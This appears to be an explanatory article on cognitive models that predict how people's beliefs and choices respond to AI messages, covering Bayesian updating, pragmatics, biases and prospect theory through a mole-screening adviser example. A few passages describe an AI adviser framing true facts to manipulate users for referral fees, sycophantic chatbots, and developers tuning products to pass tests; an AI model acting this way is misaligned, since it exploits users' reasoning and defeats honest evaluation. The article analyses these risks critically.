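# Predicting what people will believe and want when AI systems communicate with them

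## What a cognitive model of a person is and what it is for

A human cognitive model is a procedure that predicts what a person is likely to believe, want or choose, given their situation and the messages they receive. A person may write the procedure as equations, or a computer may learn it from data. Psychologists build these models to explain how people think, and test them against what people do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that talk to people also change what those people believe and do, and developers who want to predict these changes need some model of the people affected.

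A woman photographs a mole on her forearm and sends the picture to an AI adviser on her phone. The adviser replies that the mole may be malignant and that a doctor should look at it. How likely will she think cancer is, and will she make an appointment?

In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of an AI app that rates photographs of skin lesions as low or high risk. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar people who had not used the app. Over the year, 6.0% of users had a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion, against 4.6% of the others. The gap was much wider for harmless moles and benign tumours, at 5.9% against 1.7%. Even users whose lesions the app had only ever rated low risk had about twice the odds of a claim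 for a harmless lesion as their matched controls, which is hard to explain if the app's message alone drove their behaviour. Smak Gregoor and colleagues suggest that people who try such an app probably already worry more about their skin. The study was observational and cannot settle the point, but it suggests that a forecast of how people will respond to a message needs to include what they thought and wanted before it arrived.

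### The parts of a model

The first part is the message and an account of when the adviser sends it. Suppose the adviser in the example warns about 80% of malignant moles and about 20% of harmless ones. These round numbers are not far from real ones. *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on the Dutch study, reports that the app flags 87–95% of cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 70–78% of harmless lesions (its specificity), so it raises false alarms on 22–30% of harmless lesions. Other apps catch fewer cancers. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk.

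A model usually represents how strongly the person believes something as a probability. The prior is the probability she gives to cancer before the message, and the posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. If her prior is 10% and she takes the adviser's error rates at face value, her posterior is about 31%. Out of 100 moles like hers, the adviser would flag 8 of the 10 malignant ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so 8 of the 26 flagged moles would be malignant. Real people may change their beliefs by more than this, or hardly at all.

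The model represents her wants as utilities. A utility is a number for how good or bad a person considers an outcome, and only the comparison between outcomes matters. Suppose a visit to the doctor has a utility of −20 for her, counting the lost morning and the dread of it, and leaving a malignant mole untreated has a utility of −100. Leaving a harmless mole alone has a utility of 0. For simplicity, assume that a visit removes all the danger.

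The last part is a choice rule, which turns beliefs and wants into an action. Under the strictest rule, she takes whichever option has the lower expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability. Before the warning, the expected loss is 10 for waiting and 20 for the visit, so she waits. After the warning, the expected loss for waiting is about 31, so she goes. She switches when the chance of cancer passes 20%. Most modellers use a looser rule called noisy-rational choice, under which a person picks better options more often, but not always.

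We can check this basic model against a trial in which people got medical advice from a machine. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which had 600 lay participants in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treatment at home. They then saw advice from either the symptom checker Ada or the March 2024 version of ChatGPT, and chose again. In the Ada group 73% kept their first choice, and in the ChatGPT group 83% did. Some of these people already agreed with the advice, so the figures don't measure how many resisted it, but a forecaster who knew only the advice would have missed much of what determined people's final choices.

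Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the systems. Some participants had felt fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent, then read a list of alarming diagnoses, felt confused, and decided to see a doctor quickly to end the confusion. A model with only a prior, a posterior and medical costs seems too simple here, because it would not predict this behaviour. A modeller would have to add something, perhaps a cost of remaining unsure.

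### Running the model forward and backward

To run a model forward is to start from beliefs and wants and work out what the person will do, as in the calculation above. The same model also runs backward, from what a person did or said to the beliefs and wants that would explain it. This is inverse inference. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives the usual formula, in which the bar means "given" and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to":

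P(mental state | actions) ∝ P(actions | mental state) × P(mental state)

The first term on the right is the forward model. The second is how plausible the mental state was before anyone saw the person act.

Suppose the woman gets the warning and stays at home. Beforehand, an observer thought she was equally likely to believe the warning or dismiss it. The observer also thinks that 30% of people who believe such a warning stay at home, compared with 90% of those who dismiss it. After seeing her stay at home, the observer should put the chance that she dismissed it at 90/(90 + 30), or 75%.

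The remaining 25% causes a lot of trouble in practice. Perhaps she believed every word but dreads doctors so much that a visit lowers her utility by 40 units instead of 20, which would make staying at home better for her even at a 31% chance of cancer. We cannot tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions in AI safety, illustrates the danger with a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient. An intern who assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct has to conclude either that the allergy has gone or that the doctor wants to hurt the patient. The sensible inference is that the doctor does not know about the allergy. An AI system whose model does not allow for mistaken beliefs would likewise interpret people's failures as things they wanted.

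People seem to run such models on one another, in both directions. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had 222 people play a treasure hunt in which a useful amulet was hidden with one of several wizards. At each step, a player could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch a second character who knew where the amulet was but might be after a different treasure. The researchers' model worked backward from the second character's steps to its likely goal, then forward to whether further watching would be worth the penalty. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.83, roughly as well as one half of the participants predicted the other half (0.8). On one map, adding two wizards raised the average time people spent watching from 2.86 steps to 7.0, and the model's from about 3 to 7. Versions of the model that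 could not infer goals, or could not weigh penalties, fitted less well. This is strong evidence for the approach in a small world where the experimenters had fixed the goals and the penalties. Outside the experiment, a forecaster would have to estimate these, including, for example, how much a frightened person wants to avoid a doctor's appointment.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Wang and Goel's *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (2024) traces the idea to David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 work. Chris Baker and colleagues later gave it a mathematical form called Bayesian theory of mind. As *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes it, a person perceives part of the world, combines what they perceive with what they already knew, and plans actions to get what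 they want.

The second root is Herbert Simon's work on decision-making from the 1950s onward. Simon argued that nobody has the time, memory or computing power to compare every option, though economists had mostly described people as if they could. He called decision-making under these limits bounded rationality. He also helped write EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) counts among the earliest cognitive models.

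In 1963 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked whether anyone could specify attitude change, and resistance to it, in enough detail for a computer to simulate them. *Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration* (2023) traces that question through later programs that represented political belief, such as POLITICS in 1978. In the related practice of user modelling, a system keeps a representation of what an individual user knows, believes and is trying to do. Wang and Goel note that by 2009 roboticists were building machines that modelled their users' beliefs, plans and goals.

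### Written, fitted and implicit models

A modeller can write a model by hand, as in the mole example. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a more realistic one for an AI system to use. In this model, the person acts out of habit with some probability, following a default that reflects social norms. Otherwise they make a noisy-rational choice, with one parameter for how consistently they pick the better option. The woman with the mole might ignore anything her phone tells her out of habit, and weigh her options only when the habit does not take over. Anybody can read such a model and object to a particular line, but it contains only what the modeller thought to include.

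Other models get their numbers from data. Wang and Goel describe an AI teaching assistant that answered questions for ten weeks on the discussion forum of an online class of about 376 students. Every two weeks, the researchers asked the students how intelligent, likeable and human-like they found the assistant. They then used linear regression, which predicts one measurement from a weighted sum of others, to relate these ratings to features of the students' questions. Wordier questions were associated with a lower opinion of the assistant, and more readable and more positive questions with a higher one. A system could therefore estimate what users think of it from how they write to it, without asking them. However, the correlations come from one class, and the model does not explain why wording and opinion are related.

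In practice, a modeller combines the two approaches by writing the model's structure and estimating the unknowns from data. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI assistant starts with a correct model of the environment and has to infer how fast its user's memory decays. It can then explain choices that look foolish as reasonable decisions by someone who has forgotten something. For example, a patient who does not act on a warning may have forgotten it. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the writing of the structure, with a method that proposes a Bayesian model for the situation and adjusts it step by step.

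An implicit model is one that nobody wrote as a model of a person. A language model learns to continue human text, and to do that well it presumably has to learn a good deal about how people react to things. Researchers can use this knowledge by having the model play a person. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), language models played patients reading their discharge summaries from intensive care. Given the patient's educational background, they produced accurate and actionable medical guidance 88% of the time. This is an odd measure of success for a simulated patient, since a faithful simulation would misread the summary wherever the real patient does. The paper also reports critical gaps that hinder clinical use.

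Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* that AI systems should use explicit models of the user's goals, limits and possibly false beliefs, because an understanding of people that arises as a by-product of training for other ends may be brittle. They were judging the systems of 2024, and their concern may apply less to later models. Language models are still hard to inspect, though, because they have no line that a reader can find and dispute, like the 20-unit cost of a doctor's visit in the mole example.

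### Who uses such models

Designers use cognitive models of people to test a system before real people depend on it. A self-driving car that hands control back to its driver is safe only if the handover allows for human reaction time, so its designers need at least a crude model of the driver. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that independent testers could try new AI systems on simulated people. The tests would be reliable only if the testers kept their best models private, because a developer with a copy could tune a product to pass.

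AI systems themselves can use a model of the listener to choose what to say. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) reviews methods for deciding what to explain. The AI estimates what the person thinks its model of the task is, compares that with its actual model, and explains the difference. For example, if the woman assumes that the adviser is never wrong, it should tell her its false-alarm rate.

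Trainers face the backward problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. Developers train many AI systems using ratings from evaluators, people who judge the system's behaviour. If an evaluator gives top marks to a reply that calls a malignant mole harmless, the evaluator may prefer comforting answers or may not know that the mole is malignant, and the right lesson for training is different in each case. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* writes the task as an equation, B(p) = b, where b is the behaviour the trainer observes, p is the preferences the trainer wants to infer, and B is the process that turns preferences into behaviour, including belief, attention and memory. Because the trainer uses B to work back from b to p, an error in the trainer's model of B leads to an error in the inferred preferences.

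### Why the same prediction can help or manipulate

The same survey calls human cognitive models "dual use" and gives an example. A law firm's chief executive skims a long email and misses the last line, in which a company she has been hoping to win as a client asks whether the firm would take it on. Her assistant guesses that she stopped reading early and tells her to look again. He can help only because he has a good model of her attention. Someone who wanted her to miss the line could use the same model to decide where to put it.

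Suppose the mole adviser's model correctly predicts that most users read little beyond the first sentence of a reply. An adviser built to inform would open with the recommendation and the chance that the warning is a false alarm. An adviser whose owner earns a fee for each referral could open with the word "cancer" and leave the false-alarm rate to the fourth paragraph. Even if every sentence in both replies is true, the second could reasonably be called manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Both advisers use the same forecast of what users will read, and a more accurate forecast would make either one better at its job.

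## How a message changes what a person believes

Counting 100 imaginary moles showed that the adviser's warning should raise the woman's estimate of her chance of cancer from 10% to about 31%. A modeller needs a general rule to forecast beliefs for many people and messages, and usually chooses Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

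posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the message is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. The adviser warns about 80% of malignant moles and 20% of harmless ones, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is the same 31%.

If a second adviser with the same error rates also warned her, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, its warning would multiply the odds again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. If both advisers ran the same software, the second warning would add nothing and she should stay at 31%. The wording is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also has to know what she assumes about where the messages come from.

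### Doubts about the adviser

The listener's model of the speaker is what the listener assumes about how the speaker picks messages. So far the woman has assumed that the adviser works as advertised. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50% chance that its maker, afraid of lawsuits, set it to warn about every mole. She would then expect a 90% chance of a warning if the mole is malignant (halfway between 80% and 100%) and a 60% chance if it is harmless (halfway between 20% and 100%). The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and her posterior after a warning is about 14%.

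That is below the 20% at which she would see a doctor, so she stays at home. She would do the same even if she thought there was only a 22% chance that the adviser always warns.

The warning makes her slightly more worried about the mole and much more suspicious that the app warns everybody. An app that always warns was certain to send this message, while one that works as advertised would have warned about only 26% of moles like hers. Her suspicion should therefore rise from 50% to about 79%.

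An all-clear would have lowered her estimate from 10% to under 3%, the same as if she had trusted the adviser completely, because an adviser that always warns never sends one. If she instead gave even odds that the adviser guesses at random, both its warnings and its all-clears would change her estimate less. A single number for trust is therefore not enough for a forecast, because the modeller also needs to know what the person thinks an unreliable adviser would do.

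### What a listener learns from what goes unsaid

The mole adviser has only two messages, and we assumed we knew how often it sends each. Ordinary language offers many ways to make a point, and nobody can look up how often a speaker would use each one. The rational speech acts model works out these probabilities by assuming that speakers choose words in order to be understood. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the basic version with a guessing game that Frank and Goodman described in 2012. The three objects in the game are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

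The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out the objects the word does not fit and divides belief among the rest. After hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a 50% probability each.

Next comes the speaker, who chooses a word by imagining its effect on the literal listener:

P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log L(object | word) − cost of the word])

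L is the literal listener's belief, the cost is the effort of using the word, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the better word. This is the noisy-rational choice rule applied to language. If α is 1 and we ignore costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third, because "circle" identifies it for certain and "blue" gives the literal listener only a 50% chance of getting it right. A speaker who means the blue square has no word that identifies it for certain, and says "blue" half the time and "square" the other half.

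Finally, a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the object from the word, with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihoods. The speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2 if they mean the square and 1/3 if they mean the circle, so the listener gives the square 60%. The word describes both objects equally well, but the listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The inference is stronger with a more consistent speaker, and at α = 4 the square gets about 89%. Prior beliefs can still outweigh it. At α = 1, a listener who already thought the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the square would still favour the circle.

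People could read a medical warning in the same way. Suppose the woman thinks that a mole worth showing to a doctor is equally likely to be urgent or routine. The adviser can write "see a doctor", which is true in both cases, or "see a doctor today", which is true only if the mole is urgent. If it writes "see a doctor", the same calculation gives a 75% chance that the mole is routine, because she treats the missing "today" as evidence that the mole isn't urgent. If the company's lawyers had removed "today" from everything the adviser can write, and she didn't know this, she would think the chance of an urgent mole was 25% when it was still 50%.

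Scontras and colleagues relate the speaker's rule to the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners work out unstated meanings by assuming speakers follow certain rules. The model's speaker avoids false statements, prefers words that narrow down the possibilities, and saves effort. Other researchers have extended the model to speakers who are unsure of the facts and to speakers who have goals besides informing the listener, such as being polite. A patient who thinks her doctor is trying not to frighten her would take less comfort from "let's have someone look at it" than one who thinks he is being as informative as he can. Economists study how a speaker can choose messages to influence a listener who reasons like this, and call the subject Bayesian persuasion.

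Scontras and colleagues, who work on these models, write that the predictions "consistently prove correct". Critics have questioned whether the steps match what people do. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) argues that the literal listener has no clear use in Grice's account. In its example, a hearer expects Mary to say whether she wants a cup of coffee at 6 pm, but her reply doesn't literally answer. The hearer infers a polite refusal by assuming that she is rational and sociable, without needing to imagine somebody who would take the reply literally. *Conversational Implicatures* also calls the model's speaker "naive" because it plans only for a literal-minded audience.

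A modeller can add more layers: a speaker who plans for the pragmatic listener, a listener who allows for that, and so on. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), research on human communication has mostly studied the literal listener and the pragmatic listener one level above, each paired with a speaker who plans for them. For forecasting, it matters a great deal whether people treat a machine's words as chosen with a listener in mind. It may not matter much whether they really imagine a literal listener, as long as the model predicts their beliefs correctly.

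### Measuring departures from Bayes' rule

All of these listeners, including the suspicious one, follow Bayes' rule. Real people often depart from it, and a forecaster would like to know by how much and in which direction. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a form that lets researchers estimate this from data:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where a and b are both 1. If a is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they knew before, and if b is below 1, they give too little weight to the new evidence. Suppose that for the woman with the mole a = 0.6 and b = 1. Her prior odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 3.7, as if she had started at 21% instead of 10%. The warning then multiplies the odds by 4, so she ends up believing there is about a 52% chance that she has cancer, compared with 31% for a trusting Bayesian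 and 14% for a suspicious one given the same warning.

Most of the evidence on a and b comes from experiments with urns or bags of coloured chips. Researchers tell participants how likely each urn is to be chosen and what it contains, draw some chips from one, and ask which urn the chips came from. Participants have all the information they need to calculate the correct answer, so researchers can compare their answers with it.

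### Conservatism

Conservatism means changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who pioneered this work in the 1960s, gave an example with two equally likely urns, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue. Someone draws twelve chips from one urn, and eight are red. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. In data from 16 papers on problems of this kind, b averages about 0.20 when both urns are equally likely at the start, and 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. People do better with a single chip, where b averages about 0.70.

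People's estimates fall further below the correct probability as evidence accumulates, because people attend more to proportions than to totals. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told different groups that a sample from one of two decks contained 4 cards of one kind and 2 of the other, or 8 and 4, or 40 and 20. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the likelier deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. If people treat arguments as they treat cards, an adviser that lists sixty findings may be hardly more convincing than one that lists six with the same proportion in favour.

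Psychologists have disagreed about why people underreact to evidence. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968) asked 24 students to judge which urn samples had come from, and how likely each urn was to produce various samples. The students' judgements about the urns mostly matched Bayes' rule applied to their own mistaken estimates of these likelihoods. This suggests that they combined the numbers well enough but underestimated how much a sample reveals. That can't easily explain why people also underreact to a single chip, since they presumably know how likely each urn is to produce a red one. Another suggestion is that people avoid beliefs close to certainty. This probably plays some part, but it doesn't explain why Griffin and Tversky (1992) found less extreme answers for 10 heads in 17 flips of a biased coin than for 3 heads in 3, although the two samples are equally strong evidence.

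When the experimenter draws the chips in front of the participants, they have little reason for suspicion, so their conservatism looks like an error. Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether a small change in belief is an error. If the woman moves only from 10% to 14%, she may trust the adviser and have a b of about 0.29, or she may be a perfect Bayesian who gives even odds that it warns about everything. An all-clear could separate these explanations, because it would lower her belief from 10% to about 7% if she is conservative and to below 3% if she is suspicious. It could not separate conservatism from a suspicion that the adviser guesses at random, because that suspicion would also weaken both warnings and all-clears.

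Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people do not know how a source generates its messages, researchers need further assumptions to define a single Bayesian answer to compare people's beliefs with. In their experiment, which used AI recommendations, a Grether-type rule predicted people's new beliefs less accurately than two rival rules. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) chose a specific Bayesian benchmark and found that people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy at roughly half the benchmark rate.

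An average b can also hide large differences between people. In several experiments that revealed evidence one piece at a time, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer after a new signal. Suppose half of the adviser's users ignore its warning and stay at 10%, while the other half move to 31% and go to the doctor. If every user had a b of 0.5 instead, they would all end at about 18%, and none would go.

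### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is before looking at the particular case, such as the share of moles that are malignant. Base-rate neglect means giving it too little weight, which corresponds to an a below 1. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky had people read a short description of a man called Jack, who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judge how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However strongly the description suggested an engineer, the second group's odds that Jack was one should have been about 5.4 times the first group's. Averaged over this and four similar descriptions, the two groups put the probability of an engineer at 50% and 55%, so the second group's odds were only 1.2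 times the first's.

Another well-known problem has almost the same numbers as the mole example. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was green. The chance that it was green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates in 1980, the most common answer was 80%, which ignores the base rate completely, and only about 10% came close to the correct answer. A woman who ignored the base rate in the same way would put her chance of cancer at 80% after the mole adviser's warning.

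Most experiments, however, find that people give base rates some weight, but too little. In urn experiments that show all the evidence at once, the average value of a is about 0.6.

How far this counts as an error depends partly on whether people think the base rate is relevant. Many participants in the cab problem seem to have thought the city's mix of cabs had no bearing on this one accident. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to say that blue cabs are involved in 85% of accidents, far fewer people ignored the figure. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that supposedly stable errors of this kind disappear when researchers ask about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. Later reviewers found that asking about frequencies reduces base-rate neglect but doesn't eliminate it. People can also have good reasons to discount a base rate. If the woman's 10%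 came from patients much older than she is, she would be right to give it less weight.

Some results are hard to defend this way. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) showed people a few beads from one of two boxes, and on average they gave one box a probability of 69.9%. The experimenters then drew a sample of no beads and asked again. The average fell to 66.9%, although people had no new evidence. In one of Griffin and Tversky's problems, people began with a 90% chance that one hypothesis was true and then saw ten signals, six of which supported it. The correct answer rises to 95%, but the median answer was 70%, so evidence for the hypothesis had made people less sure of it. The mole adviser could have the same problem. A woman with a = 0.6 who is 90% sure that her mole is harmless, and gets an all-clear with a likelihood ratio of 2, would end up only 88% sure.

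Base-rate neglect and conservatism can occur together, since a and b are separate numbers, and in the mole example the two biases move the woman's belief in opposite directions. The averages for a single chip (b = 0.70) and for evidence shown all at once (a = 0.60) would put her at about 41% after the warning. The averages from experiments that reveal the evidence piece by piece (b = 0.53 and a = 0.88) would put her at about 23%. The Bayesian answer is 31%, so a forecaster who uses averages from the wrong kind of experiment could be wrong about whether her belief will be too high or too low.

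### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. For a belief, that number is often the person's own last answer. In an experiment by Pitz (1969), people judged which urn chips were being drawn from, and gave a new probability after every chip. When their previous answer stayed on display, they gave more weight to chips that supported the urn they already favoured than to chips that counted against it. This bias almost disappeared when Pitz hid the previous answer or asked for only one answer at the end. In another experiment from the same year, asking after every chip made practically no difference to people's final answers, so the effect may depend on details of the procedure.

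This seems to conflict with base-rate neglect, which makes people give up their prior beliefs too easily, but Charness and Dave (2017) found both in one experiment. Their participants gave too little weight to their current belief, yet reacted more strongly to signals that agreed with it. Two similar experiments tested for this stronger reaction and did not find it.

Outside the urn experiments, the best-known evidence that people protect their existing beliefs is a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same two reports, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found fault with the report that contradicted its view, and both said afterward that their views had become more extreme. Later critics noted that this shift tends to appear when researchers ask people how much their views have changed,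 but not when they measure those views before and after people read the reports.

Even real polarisation could be a sensible response to doubts about the source. Benoît and Dubra (2018) showed that two Bayesians can move apart after reading the same evidence if they already disagree about something that affects how to interpret it. For example, someone who thinks that researchers with right-wing conclusions are often dishonest will give less weight to whichever of the two reports has a right-wing conclusion, and has probably discounted similar reports before. However, if she judges a report to be poor because she dislikes its conclusion, and then treats its supposed poor quality as a further reason for her view, she is counting the same belief twice.

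People also seem to anchor on earlier experience with an AI system. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who rated a system's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, which was a different task. The researchers treat this as a failure to start afresh, but carrying over about a third of the difference could be reasonable, because a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning a trip.

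### Good news and bad news

Asymmetric updating means responding more strongly to good news than to bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as having a car stolen, then told them how common each one was and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the misfortune was rarer than they had thought. Almost all later experiments with this design have found the same.

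Researchers disagree about whether the study design produces the asymmetry between responses to good and bad news. Whether the news is good depends on the person's own first estimate, so people who get good news about an event may differ in other ways from those who get bad news, for example by being less sure of their estimate. Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the asymmetry comes from flaws in the method. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* replied that once confounds in the critics' own experiments are corrected, the bias also appears for positive events, and people follow Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, where there is no good or bad news to prefer. If that were right, wishful thinking could not be the whole explanation. Garrett and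 Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, could not replicate the finding.

Doubts about the source could also make people respond unequally to good and bad news, without any wishful thinking. The woman who suspects that the adviser warns about everything gives its warnings a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but gives its all-clears the full ratio of 4 in the other direction. A researcher who didn't know about her suspicion would record a strong bias toward good news. If she instead suspected the adviser of telling users what they want to hear, as sycophantic chatbots do, she would discount its all-clears and appear biased toward bad news.

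Experiments that tell people how accurate the signals are avoid most of this problem. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2014) gave people an IQ test and then four signals, each 75% accurate, about whether they had scored in the top half. Participants gave good news a weight of 0.27 and bad news a weight of 0.17, whereas a Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. In the full sample, good and bad news also had unequal weights when participants judged a robot's score instead of their own. That difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who never changed their answer or changed it in the wrong direction.

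Experiments of this type have produced mixed results. Three papers, including that one, found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news (one of them only when people stood to lose money), and five found no difference. Eil and Rao (2011) found a bias toward good news when people learned how others rated their looks, but none when they learned about their intelligence. A modeller therefore has little reason to assume that the woman will believe an all-clear more readily than a warning, and would do better to estimate the two weights separately from how people like her respond to each.

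## How beliefs become choices when time, memory and attention are limited

After the same warning, the woman with the mole could put her chance of cancer at 14% if she suspects the adviser warns everybody, 31% if she trusts it, or 52% if she gives too little weight to how rare cancer is. To forecast whether she will see a doctor, a modeller has to apply a choice rule to each of these beliefs.

Under the strict rule of lowest expected loss, everyone just above the switching point would go to the doctor and everyone just below it would stay at home, but real people are not so uniform. Noisy-rational choice, which computer scientists also call the softmax or Boltzmann rule, makes the switch gradual:

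P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

Here β is the consistency parameter, which works like α in the rule for choosing words. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, her choices approach the strict rule.

To keep the numbers small, let a visit now have a loss of 1 and an untreated malignancy a loss of 4, which moves her switching point from 20% to 25%, and let β be 2. If she believes the chance of cancer is 31%, waiting has an expected loss of about 1.23, slightly worse than the visit, and the rule gives a 61% chance that she goes. If she believes the chance of cancer is 14%, the chance that she goes is 30%, and if she believes it is 52%, the chance is 89%. With no warning, she believes the chance of cancer is 10%, and the chance that she goes is 23%.

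The effect of β depends on the scale of the utilities. If we had written the same costs as 20 and 80, then with a β of 2 she would go to the doctor practically every time at 31%, and we would need a β of 0.1 to get 61% again. A modeller therefore can't use a β from another study unless both studies measure utility in the same units.

### When errors are not random

Noisy-rational choice treats mistakes as random and assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But human errors often go in the same direction. Suppose the adviser works as advertised, but all its users wrongly suspect that it may warn everybody. After a warning, they put their risk at 14%, and 70% of them stay at home. A forecaster who assumes they put it at 31% will think that visiting the doctor is their better option. No value of β can then reproduce their behaviour, because the rule predicts that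 at least half of them will go, even at β = 0, and only 30% do.

A wrong model can fit perfectly well at first. Suppose the users instead neglect the base rate, put the probability at 52%, and see a doctor 89% of the time. A forecaster who assumes they put it at 31% can match this rate by raising β to about 9. But after an all-clear, this forecaster would expect only about 1 user in 4,000 to see a doctor, while about 18% of users, who now put the probability at 6%, would go.

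Both of these errors are in the users' beliefs, so a better model of belief would account for them. But people also make lopsided choices even when they know the exact probabilities, and to predict those choices, a modeller has to change the choice rule.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces expected utility with a sum in which both the outcomes and their probabilities are distorted:

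V = sum of v(outcome) × w(probability)

The value function v measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually the person's present situation. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The weighting function w makes small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, give a common form:

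w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A worked example in the paper uses γ = 0.6 and v(x) = x^0.88 for gains. We can apply these values to the paper's choice between $1 for certain and a 1% chance of $100. Both options are worth $1 on average, but people tend to prefer the gamble. With these values, the 1% counts as 5.8% and the $100 has a value of 57.5, so the gamble scores about 3.3, compared with 1 for the certain dollar. This makes the gamble as attractive as $3.90 for certain.

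For the mole, we can keep the costs at 1 and 4 and change only the weights.

| Message and listener | Her belief | Weight it gets | Chance of a visit, unweighted | Chance of a visit, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear, trusting | 3% | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| No message | 10% | 19% | 23% | 38% |
| Warning, suspicious | 14% | 22% | 30% | 45% |
| Warning, trusting | 31% | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| Warning, neglects the base rate | 52% | 42% | 89% | 80% |

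The weights make her behaviour less sensitive to what she is told. A warning she trusts now raises the chance of a visit by only 26 percentage points, rather than 38, because she was already treating her 10% risk as if it were 19%. The weights also lower her switching point from 25% to about 18%. The greater pain of losses doesn't change which option she prefers here, since a visit and an untreated cancer are both losses.

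The effect of this distortion on choices can be small. In Wu and colleagues' example, the better of two options has an expected reward of 2.5 but feels worth 1.86, while the worse one has an expected reward of 2.3 and feels worth 2.07. They assume that people pick options in proportion to how much each seems worth, so the distortion raises the share who choose the worse option only from 48% to 53%. They aim to assign police patrols so that opportunistic offenders misjudge where crime is rewarding, and they tested the plan in simulations.

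### The best strategy after counting the cost of thinking

Prospect theory describes these distortions without explaining what causes them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, look for the cause in the limits of the mind. Since Simon's work on bounded rationality, psychologists have proposed a great many heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest starting from the assumption that people use whichever heuristic does best after subtracting the cost of the thinking:

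best heuristic = the h that maximises E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of using h]

E is the expected value. The candidates include only heuristics that a human brain can carry out, and the cost term is the time and attention the person could have spent on something else.

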